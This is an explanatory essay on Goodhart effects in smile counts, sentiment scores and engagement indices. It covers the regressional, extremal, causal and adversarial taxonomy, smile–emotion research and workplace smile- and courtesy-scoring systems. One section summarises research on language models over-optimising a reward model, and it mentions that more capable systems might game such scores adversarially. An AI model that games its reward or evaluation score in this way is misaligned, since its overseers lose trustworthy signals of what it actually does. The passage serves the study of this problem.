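# Goodhart effects in smile counts, sentiment scores and engagement indices

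## Emotion metrics and the four ways a target can fail

An emotion metric is a number computed from faces, voices, words or reactions and used as a stand-in for feeling, satisfaction or attention. There are three main kinds. A smile count is the number, frequency or rated strength of the smiles that software detects in a person or group; a hotel could use a camera at its reception desk to log smiles per hour. A sentiment score rates how positive or negative a text or voice is, using either a list of good and bad words or a classifier, a program that has learned the distinction from labelled examples. A retailer could report the average score of its customer reviews each week. An engagement index scores attention or involvement from signs such as gaze, posture, brain signals, clicks or emoji reactions. In a similar real case, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental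 Challenge for AI* that Google treated hours of viewing on YouTube as a sign of how happy viewers were with what they had found.

The goal is what the user of a metric wants to know or increase, and one metric can serve some goals better than others. Suppose a receptionist is having a wretched day but smiles at every guest. If the hotel wants to know how its staff feel, her smile count is misleading. If it wants to please guests, her smiles may still help, because guests see only the display, meaning the outward sign of a feeling, whether or not she has that feeling. Using smiles to measure mood assumes that the receptionist's feelings cause them, whereas using smiles to please guests depends on how they make the guests feel. An order to smile more can therefore please guests while making the smile count a worse measure of how staff feel.

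Watch time can also be treated as a measure of either revenue or happiness. More viewing can bring in more advertising revenue whatever the viewer feels, but it is a less reliable sign of happiness. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whom Thomas and Uminsky cite, says that the metric rewarded conspiracy videos because a viewer who comes to believe that all other media lie will keep watching. This is one insider's account, not a measurement, but he describes a plausible way for watch time to rise without viewers becoming happier.

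### Goodhart and Campbell

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had kept a stable relation to it. In most cases the relation then broke down. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

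Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, judges that Goodhart and Campbell reached the idea independently and that Campbell apparently got there first. Neither man wrote the slogan that most people now call Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim credits it to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase (he calls her Mary), while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern formulation to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

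Goodhart's and Campbell's original statements differ slightly. The regularity Goodhart described can collapse without anyone cheating, but Campbell's law involves corruption, which requires people who know about the indicator and want something from it.

### Choosing by the score

Garrabrant separated four mechanisms in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and the joint paper with Manheim gave them simple models. In their set-up, a regulator has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it picks a cut-off c and keeps whatever scores at or above c. For emotion metrics, the regulator is the organisation or algorithm that computes the score and acts on it. A hotel chain, for example, might hire receptionists from short video interviews. The chain is the regulator, M is each applicant's smile score, and G is how much the applicant would enjoy the work.

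An imperfect score is enough to produce the regressional effect. The model is M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. An applicant's smiles reflect her enjoyment of people, but also the lighting, the shape of her mouth and whether the interviewer made a joke. Those at the top of the list tend to have both more enjoyment and more luck than average, so on average they will enjoy the job less than their scores suggest, but still more than the applicants further down. *Goodhart Taxonomy* accordingly calls this effect the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid.

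That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that the effect of selection depends on how often very large values occur. Where large true values are more common than large errors, selection stays useful. As the errors' tail grows heavier, stricter selection stops helping and can eventually lower the true value of what is selected. For example, a camera that occasionally logs a facial twitch as four hundred smiles would put people who twitched, rather than cheerful people, at the top of the hotel's list.

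*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a published reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that this is not a Goodhart effect, because a mediocre measure that stays equally mediocre among high scorers has not ceased to be a good measure, and no regularity has collapsed. That is a fair reading of Goodhart's sentence. But a manager who takes the top scores at face value will be wrong in a predictable direction, which seems reason enough to keep the effect on the list.

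The extremal effect appears when pressure drives the score into a range where its earlier relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. One is a change in regime, written G = M + x up to some threshold a, and G = M + y above it. Suppose more smiling goes with more enjoyment up to twenty smiles an hour, and extra smiles beyond that come mostly from nerves. Then y lies well below x. A cut-off of fifteen serves the hotel well, but a cut-off of forty staffs its desks with anxious people. Instruments can produce the same break, as in the paper's example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds beyond its design limits.

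The other way is model insufficiency, in which the relation is the same everywhere but the hotel learned a simplified version of it. Perhaps its trial covered staff who smiled five to fifteen times an hour, and a straight line fit their results well, but the true curve flattens at thirty. The terms the hotel left out had little effect within the trial range but have a large effect at the smile rates of the staff it ends up hiring. Better data from the ordinary range can correct this kind of error, but they cannot reveal a regime that occurs only outside that range.

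Garrabrant uses basketball to distinguish the regressional and extremal effects. In the regressional case, height correlates with skill, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6′3″, because height is a noisy measure of skill. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, illustrates the extremal effect. He needed leg braces to walk because his height came from a pituitary disorder, a different process from ordinary growth.

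### Changing the score

So far the hotel has not changed anyone. Selection means choosing among existing people, texts or outputs by their score. Intervention means changing the score or something that causes it. The causal effect, in which the score rises by a route that bypasses the goal, arises only under intervention. *Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies this effect by the fact that it disappears when one only samples cases that already score high.

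A mistaken belief about causes can still hurt someone who only selects. Manheim's example is colleges that admit by school grades. Pupils who take easier classes get higher grades, other things equal, so a college may end up with students who care more about grades than learning, even if no pupil has changed his behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this harm as a regressional or extremal effect.

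For intervention proper they draw three diagrams, according to where the regulator reaches into the causal structure.

- **A shared cause.** Quiet shifts make receptionists enjoy the work and also make them smile. The hotel gives everyone quiet shifts. Enjoyment and smiles may both go up, so this can be a good policy. But the differences in smiling that remain come from other things, and the score no longer shows who enjoys the job. Pushing further on the strength of that score may achieve little or do harm.
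- **An intermediary.** Enjoyment makes a receptionist look up and greet people, and greeting people makes her smile. The hotel obliges all staff to look up and greet. Smiles rise, and they no longer depend on enjoyment, which may not have moved at all.
- **The metric itself.** The hotel lowers the threshold at which its software counts a smile. The monthly figure improves and nothing else in the building changes.

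A regulator can understand the causal structure perfectly and still destroy the relation by acting on it. The paper compares this to a developer who uses a good model of local wind to site windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

### When someone else wants the score to rise

In the adversarial effect, an agent with its own goals changes what the metric measures. The agent may be one of the people measured or a third party. Manheim and Garrabrant split these cases by where the agent's motive comes from.

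In adversarial misalignment the agent already wants something, knows that the regulator will select on the metric, and gets its own pressure in first. This is where they place Campbell's law, and their model of it has two lines:

M_R = G_R + X  
M_A = G_A × X

Suppose that the regulator, R, is the hotel and the agent, A, is a recruitment agency that supplies its applicants. G_R is an applicant's enjoyment of the work, X is smiling unrelated to enjoyment, and G_A is the commission the agency would earn on the applicant. The agency puts forward people who combine a high commission with a habitual smile, and the hotel picks the highest smile scores from that shortlist. The agency's favourites get the jobs without anyone lying or changing how they smile. Across all job-seekers, the agency's sorting rule, M_A, has no correlation with commission. Strictly, this holds only if X averages zero and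 is independent of the commission, conditions that the paper does not state. Among heavy smilers, whom the hotel was going to choose anyway, the correlation is positive, so the rule is useful to the agency only because the hotel selects on smiles.

In a cobra effect, the regulator's reward creates the motive. The name comes from a story about colonial India that the paper treats as only supposedly historical. British authorities paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Formally, the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Once the hotel pays a bonus per smile, a receptionist who had never thought about smile counts has a reason to look for any neglected cause of them, such as grinning at the camera while the lobby is empty. Manheim's classroom version fits engagement indices well. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn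 more and announces marks for asking questions, and students then ask questions that hold up the lesson.

In another, non-causal variety, the rewarded agent only selects which data to submit. If the hotel lets staff choose ten minutes of their own footage, they will submit the ten minutes that happened to score highest.

Misalignment and cobra effects are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. An applicant wanted the job before the hotel bought its camera, which looks like misalignment, but the hotel gave her a reason to practise smiling when it announced that smiles would decide who was hired.

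### Who applies the pressure, and how the relation breaks

The four names do not all answer the same question. "Regressional", "extremal" and "causal" describe how the relation between metric and goal breaks. "Adversarial" describes who applies the pressure. An agent who wants to spoil or exploit a smile score has no fourth way of doing it: he must add to the noise, push the score out of its familiar range, or raise it by a route that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge this when they write that other agents produce failures "following any of the earlier paradigms". Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, builds his whole account of several interacting agents on the same footing. The two questions can therefore cross:

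| How the relation breaks | The hotel applies the pressure | Applicants or staff apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It hires the top scorers on one short video each | Applicants record twenty videos and send the one with most smiles |
| Extremal | It raises the cut-off above any score seen in its trial | Staff hold a grin all shift, at rates nobody saw in the trial |
| Causal | It loosens the software's definition of a smile | Staff smile at the camera when no guest is there |

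The columns call for different remedies. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the metric secret from the people it measures, which might stop applicants from sending their best of twenty but does not stop a hotel from setting its own cut-off too high. For the extremal effect, the post recommends choosing a high score rather than the highest. This restrains the hotel but does not protect against other people exploiting the score, and Manheim says the same of approaches that limit optimisation in general.

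*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that defining it by agents while defining the others by statistics makes it very hard to show that the categories are exclusive and exhaustive. It then softens both criticisms, conceding that mixed definitions may be the best anyone can do with such a many-sided phenomenon, and that "adversarial" is a good category, though still far broader than the others and in need of subdivision. One proposed subdivision separates agents who find it easier to deceive the measurer than to achieve the goal. Manheim replied in the comments that he and Garrabrant had always considered the adversarial case the least clear, and that all failures with several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

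Manheim's 2018 paper had already attempted a finer division, and two of its classes apply to emotion metrics. In input spoofing and filtering, someone feeds the measurer false evidence or hides true evidence. A business can raise its sentiment score by posting false reviews or by discouraging reviews from the customers likely to be least satisfied. In Manheim's model of accidental steering, several agents without ill will each move the metric by less than the safe amount a, but their contributions add up to more than a. The training department, the lobby music and a friendly rivalry between shifts might each raise smiling harmlessly, but together raise it so much that the smile count no longer means anything. The question of who causes a failure therefore has more possible answers than a measurer or an adversary.

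To identify which failure dominates in a given case, we therefore need to know both who is putting pressure on the metric and how its relation to what it is meant to measure breaks down. The case of the applicant with twenty videos, for example, is both adversarial and regressional.

### Training a machine against a score

When a metric is applied to a language model, a program that generates text, its scores can be used to change the model directly. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of its answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that reads an answer and returns a single number r. In the most common form, the probability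 that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so only the difference between the two scores matters. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model drifts too far from the starting model. If the human feedback consists of smiles, hearts or thumbs-up, the reward model is itself an emotion metric.

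Developers can also use the reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is pure selection. Reinforcement learning counts as intervention because it changes the language model, but it does so by scoring samples and favouring those that score highest, so the distinction is less sharp than the one between hiring receptionists and coaching them.

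Gao and colleagues compared the two methods. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. They attributed part of the shortfall to the regressional effect and the eventual fall mainly to the extremal effect. The extremal effect could occur with answer length, for example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps. Length can also illustrate the causal effect. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, padding an answer adds length without improving it.

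They judged their models, from the GPT-3 family, incapable of adversarial strategies, so they expected no adversarial effect in these runs, but they warned that more capable systems might break the pattern. On their account, then, all the pressure came from the measuring system. The experiment also defined the goal as the gold model's score, so it could not measure any difference between what raters approve of and what they actually want, a gap that matters a good deal for emotion metrics.

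## How well smiles track feelings and sales before anyone is scored

A smile count can be a poor guide to feelings even before anyone tries to raise it. We need to know how poor in order to tell the damage done by a bonus or a quota from a weakness that was already there. Most psychological studies of how well smiles track feelings take place in laboratories, where researchers show people something funny, sad or disgusting, record their faces and ask how they feel. They often report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation.

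### Smiles and felt emotion

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in three meta-analyses. The first included only complete expressions, coded with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle movements. The average effect size for how often an emotion and its expected expression occurred together was .13. It rose to .23 when they also included partial expressions and other coding methods. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and that of the expected expression averaged .30.

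*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier meta-analysis by the same two psychologists, which gave similar results. Across 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the correlation averaged .31 and ranged from .06 to .45 depending on the emotion. The expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average.

A hotel that counts smiles has little use for an average correlation between feeling and expression that includes disgust and fear. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, reviewed laboratory experiments one emotion at a time and separated amusement from other kinds of happiness. They also separated two questions that a single correlation can mix up: whether people who feel more also smile more than others do (a between-people correlation), and whether someone smiles more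 at the moments when she feels more (a within-person correlation).

| Feeling | Correlation with smiling, between people | Correlation with smiling, within one person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | .32 to .57 | .56 to .73 |
| Other positive emotions | .09 to .60 | .04 to .36 |

The .60 for other positive emotions probably belongs with amusement, because Reisenzein and colleagues suspect that amusement caused the facial expressions in those studies. Without it, the highest figure in that cell is .42. The reviewers judged that neither weak feelings nor deliberate restraint could account for the gap between feeling and facial expression that the low figures show.

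Reisenzein and colleagues consider the within-person figure the most informative about how emotion and expression go together. But a hotel choosing between applicants has to rely on the between-people figure, which is lower for amusement. Comparisons between people also reflect how readily each person smiles. If the hotel followed one receptionist from shift to shift, her habitual level of smiling would not affect the comparison.

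How often people smile also depends on the kind of event. In one experiment, single jokes made 57% of participants smile, but only 23% of participants produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes as well as lifting the corners of the mouth. Many researchers have taken this kind of smile as a sign of real happiness. An unexpected funny event made 90% of participants smile or laugh in another experiment, and a clowning experimenter got a Duchenne smile from every participant.

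Many pleasant feelings may not produce smiles. *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, found smiling in the expressions of eight. Another nine had expressions that were not specifically linked to smiling, and five had no specific facial movements. A smile count might therefore register a receptionist's amusement but miss other pleasant feelings she has about her job.

### Smiles without happiness

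The studies so far mostly measure how often happy people smile. Someone reading a smile count needs to know how often smiling people are happy, which also depends on how often people smile when they are not happy. Barrett and colleagues point out that most published studies do not report that last rate.

A job that calls for polite smiling can make smiles a weaker measure of amusement even before an employer starts counting them. Suppose half of a hotel receptionist's guests amuse her, and she smiles at 57% of those, the rate for single jokes. If she also smiles at 20% of the other guests, about 74% of her smiles accompany amusement. If politeness makes her smile at half of the others, and she still smiles just as often when amused, the figure falls to 53%, barely above the 50% one would guess without seeing her face.

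Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, which suggest that smiling can depend more on social contact than on happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile in the first study, and 25 of 119 did in the second. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time, and contact with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness.

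*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) describes two neural systems that can produce a smile, one that moves the face involuntarily with emotion and another under voluntary control. Some patients with neurological damage can pose a smile but do not smile spontaneously at a pleasant event, while others smile spontaneously but cannot pose a smile. In most people the two systems work together, and a camera records their combined result.

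Researchers disagree about how weak the link between emotions and facial expressions is. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy argue in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) that the same analyses show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Dawel and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that people are more likely to smile when happy than when not, but that the relation is weak and variable.

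Much of this disagreement is about what standard to judge the correlation by. A correlation of .3 is good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are related, and it compares well with other findings in the field. An employer who relies on that correlation to decide whom to hire needs a different standard.

### What selection on smiles delivers

Return to the hotel that hires on smile scores. Put the score M and the goal G, how much an applicant would enjoy the work, on a common scale where each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If the relation between them is a straight line, its slope is the correlation, and an applicant with score m has an expected goal of

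E[G | M = m] = r × m

If smile scores and enjoyment of the work are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, and an employer hires the 10% of applicants who score highest on smiles, everyone hired will score at least 1.282 standard deviations above the applicant average. Their smile scores will average 1.755 standard deviations above it (about the 96th percentile), but their enjoyment will average only 0.3 × 1.755 = 0.53 above (about the 70th). Roughly 29% of those hired will enjoy the work less than the average applicant would.

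This is an example of the regressional effect. In the earlier model, M = G + noise, a correlation of 0.3 means that the noise has about ten times the variance of the goal, so most of an exceptional score comes from noise. The hotel still gains from selecting, because it can expect 0.53 instead of the 0 it could expect from hiring at random, but it would be wrong to expect 1.755.

A stricter cutoff raises the selected group's average enjoyment but also widens the gap between its smile score and its enjoyment. The top 1% average 2.665 standard deviations on the score and about 0.80 on enjoyment. The gap grows from 1.23 to 1.87 standard deviations, even though the relation between smiles and enjoyment has not changed.

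The result depends heavily on which correlation the hotel assumes:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Average goal of the top 10%, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| .09 | Happiness in interaction studies, lowest in Reisenzein and colleagues | 0.16 |
| .30 | Average over six emotions in Durán and Fernández-Dols | 0.53 |
| .32 | Amusement at funny films, lowest | 0.56 |
| .42 | Happiness in interaction studies, highest | 0.74 |
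| .57 | Amusement at funny films, highest | 1.00 |

For a reception desk, the interaction studies seem a better guide than the funny films, and they suggest that smiles are somewhere between almost useless and moderately helpful as a measure of happiness. This may overstate their value to the hotel, because the studies compare a smile with a feeling at about the same time, while the hotel wants to predict enjoyment over months. Suppose happiness during the interview correlates 0.5 with later enjoyment, and smiles carry no other information about that enjoyment. If smiles correlate 0.3 with happiness during the interview, their correlation with later enjoyment is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The 10% of applicants who smile most would then average only 0.26 standard deviations above the mean in later enjoyment.

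The formula holds only if the relation is a straight line, and the figure of 1.755 is correct only if scores are normally distributed. Rare but enormous camera errors, like the twitch logged as four hundred smiles, would violate both conditions.

### Adding the software's errors

Most of the laboratory studies measured smiles with trained observers or electrodes over the smiling muscle, but a hotel would use software, which also makes errors. If those errors are unrelated to how people feel, the correlations multiply again. For example, if the software's count correlates 0.8 with an expert's, a correlation of 0.3 between expert-coded smiles and enjoyment drops to 0.24. The 10% of people with the highest smile counts then average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean in enjoyment, instead of 0.53.

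The 0.8 is an assumption, because researchers usually test such software in other ways. Barrett and colleagues report that programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. A 2017 contest tested 38 algorithms, trained on a million images, on less tidy pictures, and accuracy fell below 83%. They scored below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of real movements detected. Software has probably improved since these tests, but even a perfect smile detector would only bring the hotel's figure back to 0.3.

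Some comparisons between software and feelings look more encouraging. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, which reviews research on a computer tutor, reports that face-reading software agreed with students' own accounts 84% of the time for happiness, but only 7.14% for surprise. These percentages can't be converted into correlations, because they depend on how common each emotion is. Two observers who each wrote "happy" at random nine times out of ten would agree 82% of the time.

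Averaging across viewers can make smiles a better measure of feelings. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* averaged viewers' responses to each video advert and found strong positive correlations between smiling movements and joy. One viewer may have a naturally stern face and another may be distracted, but much of this individual variation cancels out across an audience. If a single viewer's smiles correlate 0.3 with how enjoyable an advert generally is, and viewers' errors are independent, the average for 50 viewers correlates about 0.91 with it.

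Averaging helps an advertiser choose between adverts more than it helps a hotel choose between people. The hotel could film an applicant ten times, which would average out the effect of a bad joke or poor lighting, but her usual reserve would appear in all ten recordings. Averaging also doesn't show which feeling the smiles reflect. In the advert study, the same facial movements also correlated with surprise, probably because most of the adverts were pleasant and viewers who were surprised were also enjoying themselves.

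### Smiles and sales in 576 stores

In *Untangling the Relationship between Displayed Emotions and Organizational Sales*, Sutton and Rafaeli (1988) studied 576 convenience stores and found that those whose clerks displayed more pleasant emotions tended to have lower sales. They had expected these stores to sell more.

A qualitative study by Sutton and Rafaeli pointed to the pace of the store, meaning the time pressure on clerks and customers, as the reason clerks were less friendly where sales were higher, rather than to friendliness putting customers off. High sales were a sign of a busy store, and norms favoured neutral behaviour in busy stores and friendliness in slow ones. When Sutton and Rafaeli reanalysed their original data, they found that clerks in fast-paced stores with high sales and long lines were less likely to display positive feelings.

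The explanation came after the surprising result, and the reanalysis used the same stores, so it is weaker evidence than a fresh sample would have been. But the fieldwork was a separate source of evidence, and the explanation is plausible. A clerk with a long line has less time for pleasantries, and the customers waiting may prefer that the clerk skip them.

In this account pace is a shared cause, but it pushes the metric and the goal in opposite directions. A busy store takes in more money and gets fewer smiles. A small model shows how this can hide a benefit from smiling. Let P be pace, D the amount of pleasant display and S sales, each with a standard deviation of 1:

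D = −cP + other influences on display  
S = aP + bD + other influences on sales

Here a is how strongly pace goes with sales, b is the effect of smiling itself on sales, and c is how strongly pace suppresses smiles. If the other influences are independent of pace and of each other, the correlation between smiles and sales is b − ac. It is negative whenever ac exceeds b, even if smiling itself increases sales. With invented values of a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and c = 0.4, the correlation is −0.14.

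### What a manager would get wrong

Suppose a manager believes that friendly stores sell more, and picks the 10% with the most smiles to reward them or copy their methods. Under the invented values, he has picked quiet stores, whose sales average 1.755 × −0.14, or about a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. This is worse than the regressional effect, in which high scorers are still better than average. The manager assumed a positive correlation where the real one was negative, so his choice backfires even though nobody has gamed the count and no earlier relation has broken down.

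If he knew about the negative correlation, he could use it to select stores. Those with few smiles would tend to be busy, so he might reasonably send them extra stock. But the correlation would not justify ordering clerks to stop smiling in the hope of attracting customers. For that decision he needs b, which he can't get from the overall correlation. Comparing equally busy stores would give him a better estimate, though their clerks might still differ in other ways that affect sales.

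Ordering staff to smile more causes a different problem. The order changes D but not P, so it brings in no more customers. If b is positive, sales rise a little. If longer greetings hold up the queue, sales could fall in busy stores but not in quiet ones. Either way, smiles become a less reliable sign of which stores are busy.

He could also raise smiles by changing the pace. A second clerk at the till would shorten the queue and might increase both smiles and sales. Closing the car park would also give clerks more time to be friendly, but it would probably reduce sales by keeping customers away. Both changes would count as improvements if he measured only smiles.

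Whether emotional display rules work also depends on the goal. Christoforou and Ashforth (2015), in *Revisiting the Display Rule*, studied how explicitly employers tell salespeople which emotions to show. Customer satisfaction rose with explicitness, but sales performance was highest when instructions were moderately explicit and staff had plenty of discretion. The study measured the instructions rather than how often staff smiled. Still, a retailer that kept making its rules more explicit could see satisfaction rise and expect sales to follow, even though it had already passed the point where sales were highest.

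## Staff scored on smiles and courteous words

Some shops check whether their staff are friendly by sending in mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and report on the service. Other employers use software. A Tokyo railway scored its staff's smiles in 2009, a Japanese supermarket chain did something similar in 2024, and in 2026 an American burger chain was testing headsets that detect courteous words.

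These employers want to please customers, so the weak link between smiles and feelings matters less to them. They need to know whether a higher score means friendlier service, and whether customers like it.

### Smiling at a camera before work

Keihin Electric Express Railway scored the smiles of 530 staff at 15 stations when they reported for work each day. Greenemeier's *The science of smiles* relays the details from the Mainichi Daily News, a Japanese newspaper. Smile Scan, a camera and computer system from the firm Omron, analysed eye movements, lip curves and wrinkles, and rated each smile from 0 (scowling) to 100 (glowing). Low scores triggered automatic advice such as "Lift up your mouth corners". The railway wanted staff to carry a printed picture of their best smile to copy when they met passengers.

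Staff received their own scores. Greenemeier mentions no ranking, bonus or penalty, so the only known consequence of a poor smile was the advice. His account describes 2009 and does not show whether the railway still used Smile Scan at the end of 2026.

Smile Scan measured the railway's staff before they had served any of the day's roughly 1.2 million passengers. An employee could score 95 at seven in the morning and then scowl for the rest of the shift. The score measured whether staff could produce a certain smile on request, which is sensible to check in training but a poor guide to how they treat passengers.

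### AEON's terminal and the mystery shoppers

In July 2024 the supermarket chain AEON announced that it was using "Mr Smile", a smile-scoring system made by the Japanese company InstaVR, in about 240 stores. IoTBiz's *【イオン】笑顔・発声トレーニングAI端末「スマイルくん」を導入し、従業員のスキルアップを実現*, a trade-site article that restates the announcement, describes a terminal that staff greet when they arrive for work. The software analyses more than 450 points on the face, along with the volume, clarity and pitch of the voice. It scores features of the smile, such as the eyes and mouth, on a 100-point scale and gives immediate feedback. Staff earn experience points based on their results, and the exercises become harder and more varied as they move up through the levels.

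The system also stores these results in a database, so AEON's managers can follow each employee's progress, compare stores and departments, and praise or give awards to people who reach high levels. IoTBiz mentions no effect on pay, but awards and comparisons between departments give staff more reason to raise their scores than Smile Scan's advice did.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Teaching How to Smile Beautifully* reports instead that the system scores clerks while they greet customers. IoTBiz's account of a training terminal is more likely to be right, because it follows the company's announcement more closely. If so, Mr Smile, like Smile Scan, does not score the smiles that customers get.

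AEON tried to find out whether the training carried over to the shop floor. It tested the terminal on about 3,400 staff in eight stores and, according to IoTBiz, ran a mystery-shopper survey in the trial stores over three months. The rate at which staff smiled at and greeted customers reportedly rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The Star, carrying a South China Morning Post report, gives AEON's claim as an improvement of "up to 1.6 times" in "service attitude", which could be misread as referring to the terminal's own scores.

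The mystery shopper survey is better evidence than a rise in the terminal's scores would have been, because shoppers would have noticed no difference if staff had only learned to smile at the terminal. But the survey still measured staff's outward behaviour. AEON says its aim is to maximise customer satisfaction, and the 1.6 figure doesn't show whether customers were more satisfied or bought more.

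The size of the improvement is also hard to judge, because the announcement gives a ratio without the rates behind it. If staff had smiled and greeted in 10% of encounters, the new rate would be 16%, and if they had done so in 60%, it would be 96%. We can infer only that the original rate was at most 62.5%, since 1.6 times anything higher would exceed 100%.

The announcement also doesn't mention comparison stores without terminals. Staff in the trial presumably knew that their employer was newly interested in smiling, and a stern memo about it might have had some of the same effect. The three-month trial was also short enough for novelty to affect the results, particularly since AEON designed the terminal to feel like a game. To separate the terminal's effect from these influences, AEON would have needed to send mystery shoppers to similar stores that received a memo but no terminal.

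Public reports describe a large deployment of Mr Smile in 2024, supported by one encouraging but uncontrolled trial. IoTBiz and The Star do not give its status at the end of 2026.

### Counting "please" at the drive-through

Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported for the Associated Press that the chain was testing the headsets in 500 American restaurants. A voice called Patty recites recipes to employees through the headsets and warns managers when the drinks machine is running low. The system can also track when employees say words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you" to customers, and share this with managers.

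Burger King told the Associated Press that Patty was for coaching and that it did not intend to monitor each worker. "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," the company said in a statement. It described the key words as one of many signals that help managers understand patterns of service and recognise their teams.

Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes something closer to individual scoring, in which Patty gives each interaction a politeness score that managers can see and compare with speed of service and order accuracy. The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*, which relays The Verge's interview with the chain's chief digital officer, Thibault Roux, describes managers asking how friendly their restaurant is as a whole. Even if managers saw only a figure for the whole restaurant, it would protect individuals less than it seems to, because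 a manager who knows who worked the drive-through that afternoon can often work out whose figure it is.

How the score affects employees is also unclear. Entrepreneur, citing The Tech Buzz, says it can be used in coaching conversations or performance reviews. Burger King's statement mentions only coaching and recognition. Even a score used only for coaching can put pressure on employees if their coach also sets their shifts.

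The headsets were spreading in 2026, but reports differ on how many restaurants were due to get them. Fox News' *Burger King AI listens to workers* says that the chain began with about 100 restaurants in 2025 and aimed to take Patty nationwide by the end of 2026. Burger King's spokesperson told Entrepreneur that the web and app platform behind Patty would be available in all American restaurants by the end of the year, but that the headset voice was a pilot in 500 of about 6,600. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) summarises a Capital & Main report that, by November 2026, fast-food chains were increasingly using AI to monitor staff and evaluate their dealings with customers.

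### Raising the score without improving the service

Each score leaves staff some way to raise it that does little or nothing for customers.

| System | What an employee could do | What customers would get |
|---|---|---|
| Smile Scan | Perfect one grin for the camera and drop it afterwards | No change |
| Mr Smile | Practise the greeting that the terminal likes | No change, unless the practice carries over |
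| Patty | Say the listed words in a flat voice, or use them instead of other friendly remarks | More courteous words, but not necessarily a warmer welcome |

These would be cobra effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and the relation between the metric and the goal would break causally, because staff manipulate the metric directly. The motive is strongest at AEON, where high levels can bring awards, and weakest for Smile Scan, where staff only avoid a remark about the corners of their mouths.

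These ways of gaming the score are inferences from how the systems work. Greenemeier, IoTBiz, The Star, Durbin and Entrepreneur report no case of a worker using them, and AEON's mystery-shopper result is evidence against the simplest one, in which staff smile only at the terminal. A study of gaming would have to compare the employer's score with what customers experience, before and after staff learn what raises the score.

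Staff may inflate their scores without cheating. Smile Scan told people which part of the face to move, so an obedient employee would raise her score the same way as one trying to game it. In that case, the railway was doing part of the manipulation itself. If an employee lifts the corners of her mouth because the computer told her to, her score of 90 no longer distinguishes her from a colleague who smiles readily without instruction.

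AEON's points could introduce a further distortion. If employees earn points in proportion to each day's score and keep them, a full-time worker who scores 60 on each of 200 days collects 12,000 points, while a part-time worker who scores 95 on each of 100 days collects 9,500. The full-time worker would reach the higher level despite lower daily scores. IoTBiz does not give the formula, and AEON may correct for this, but any level based on accumulated points will partly measure how often people used the terminal.

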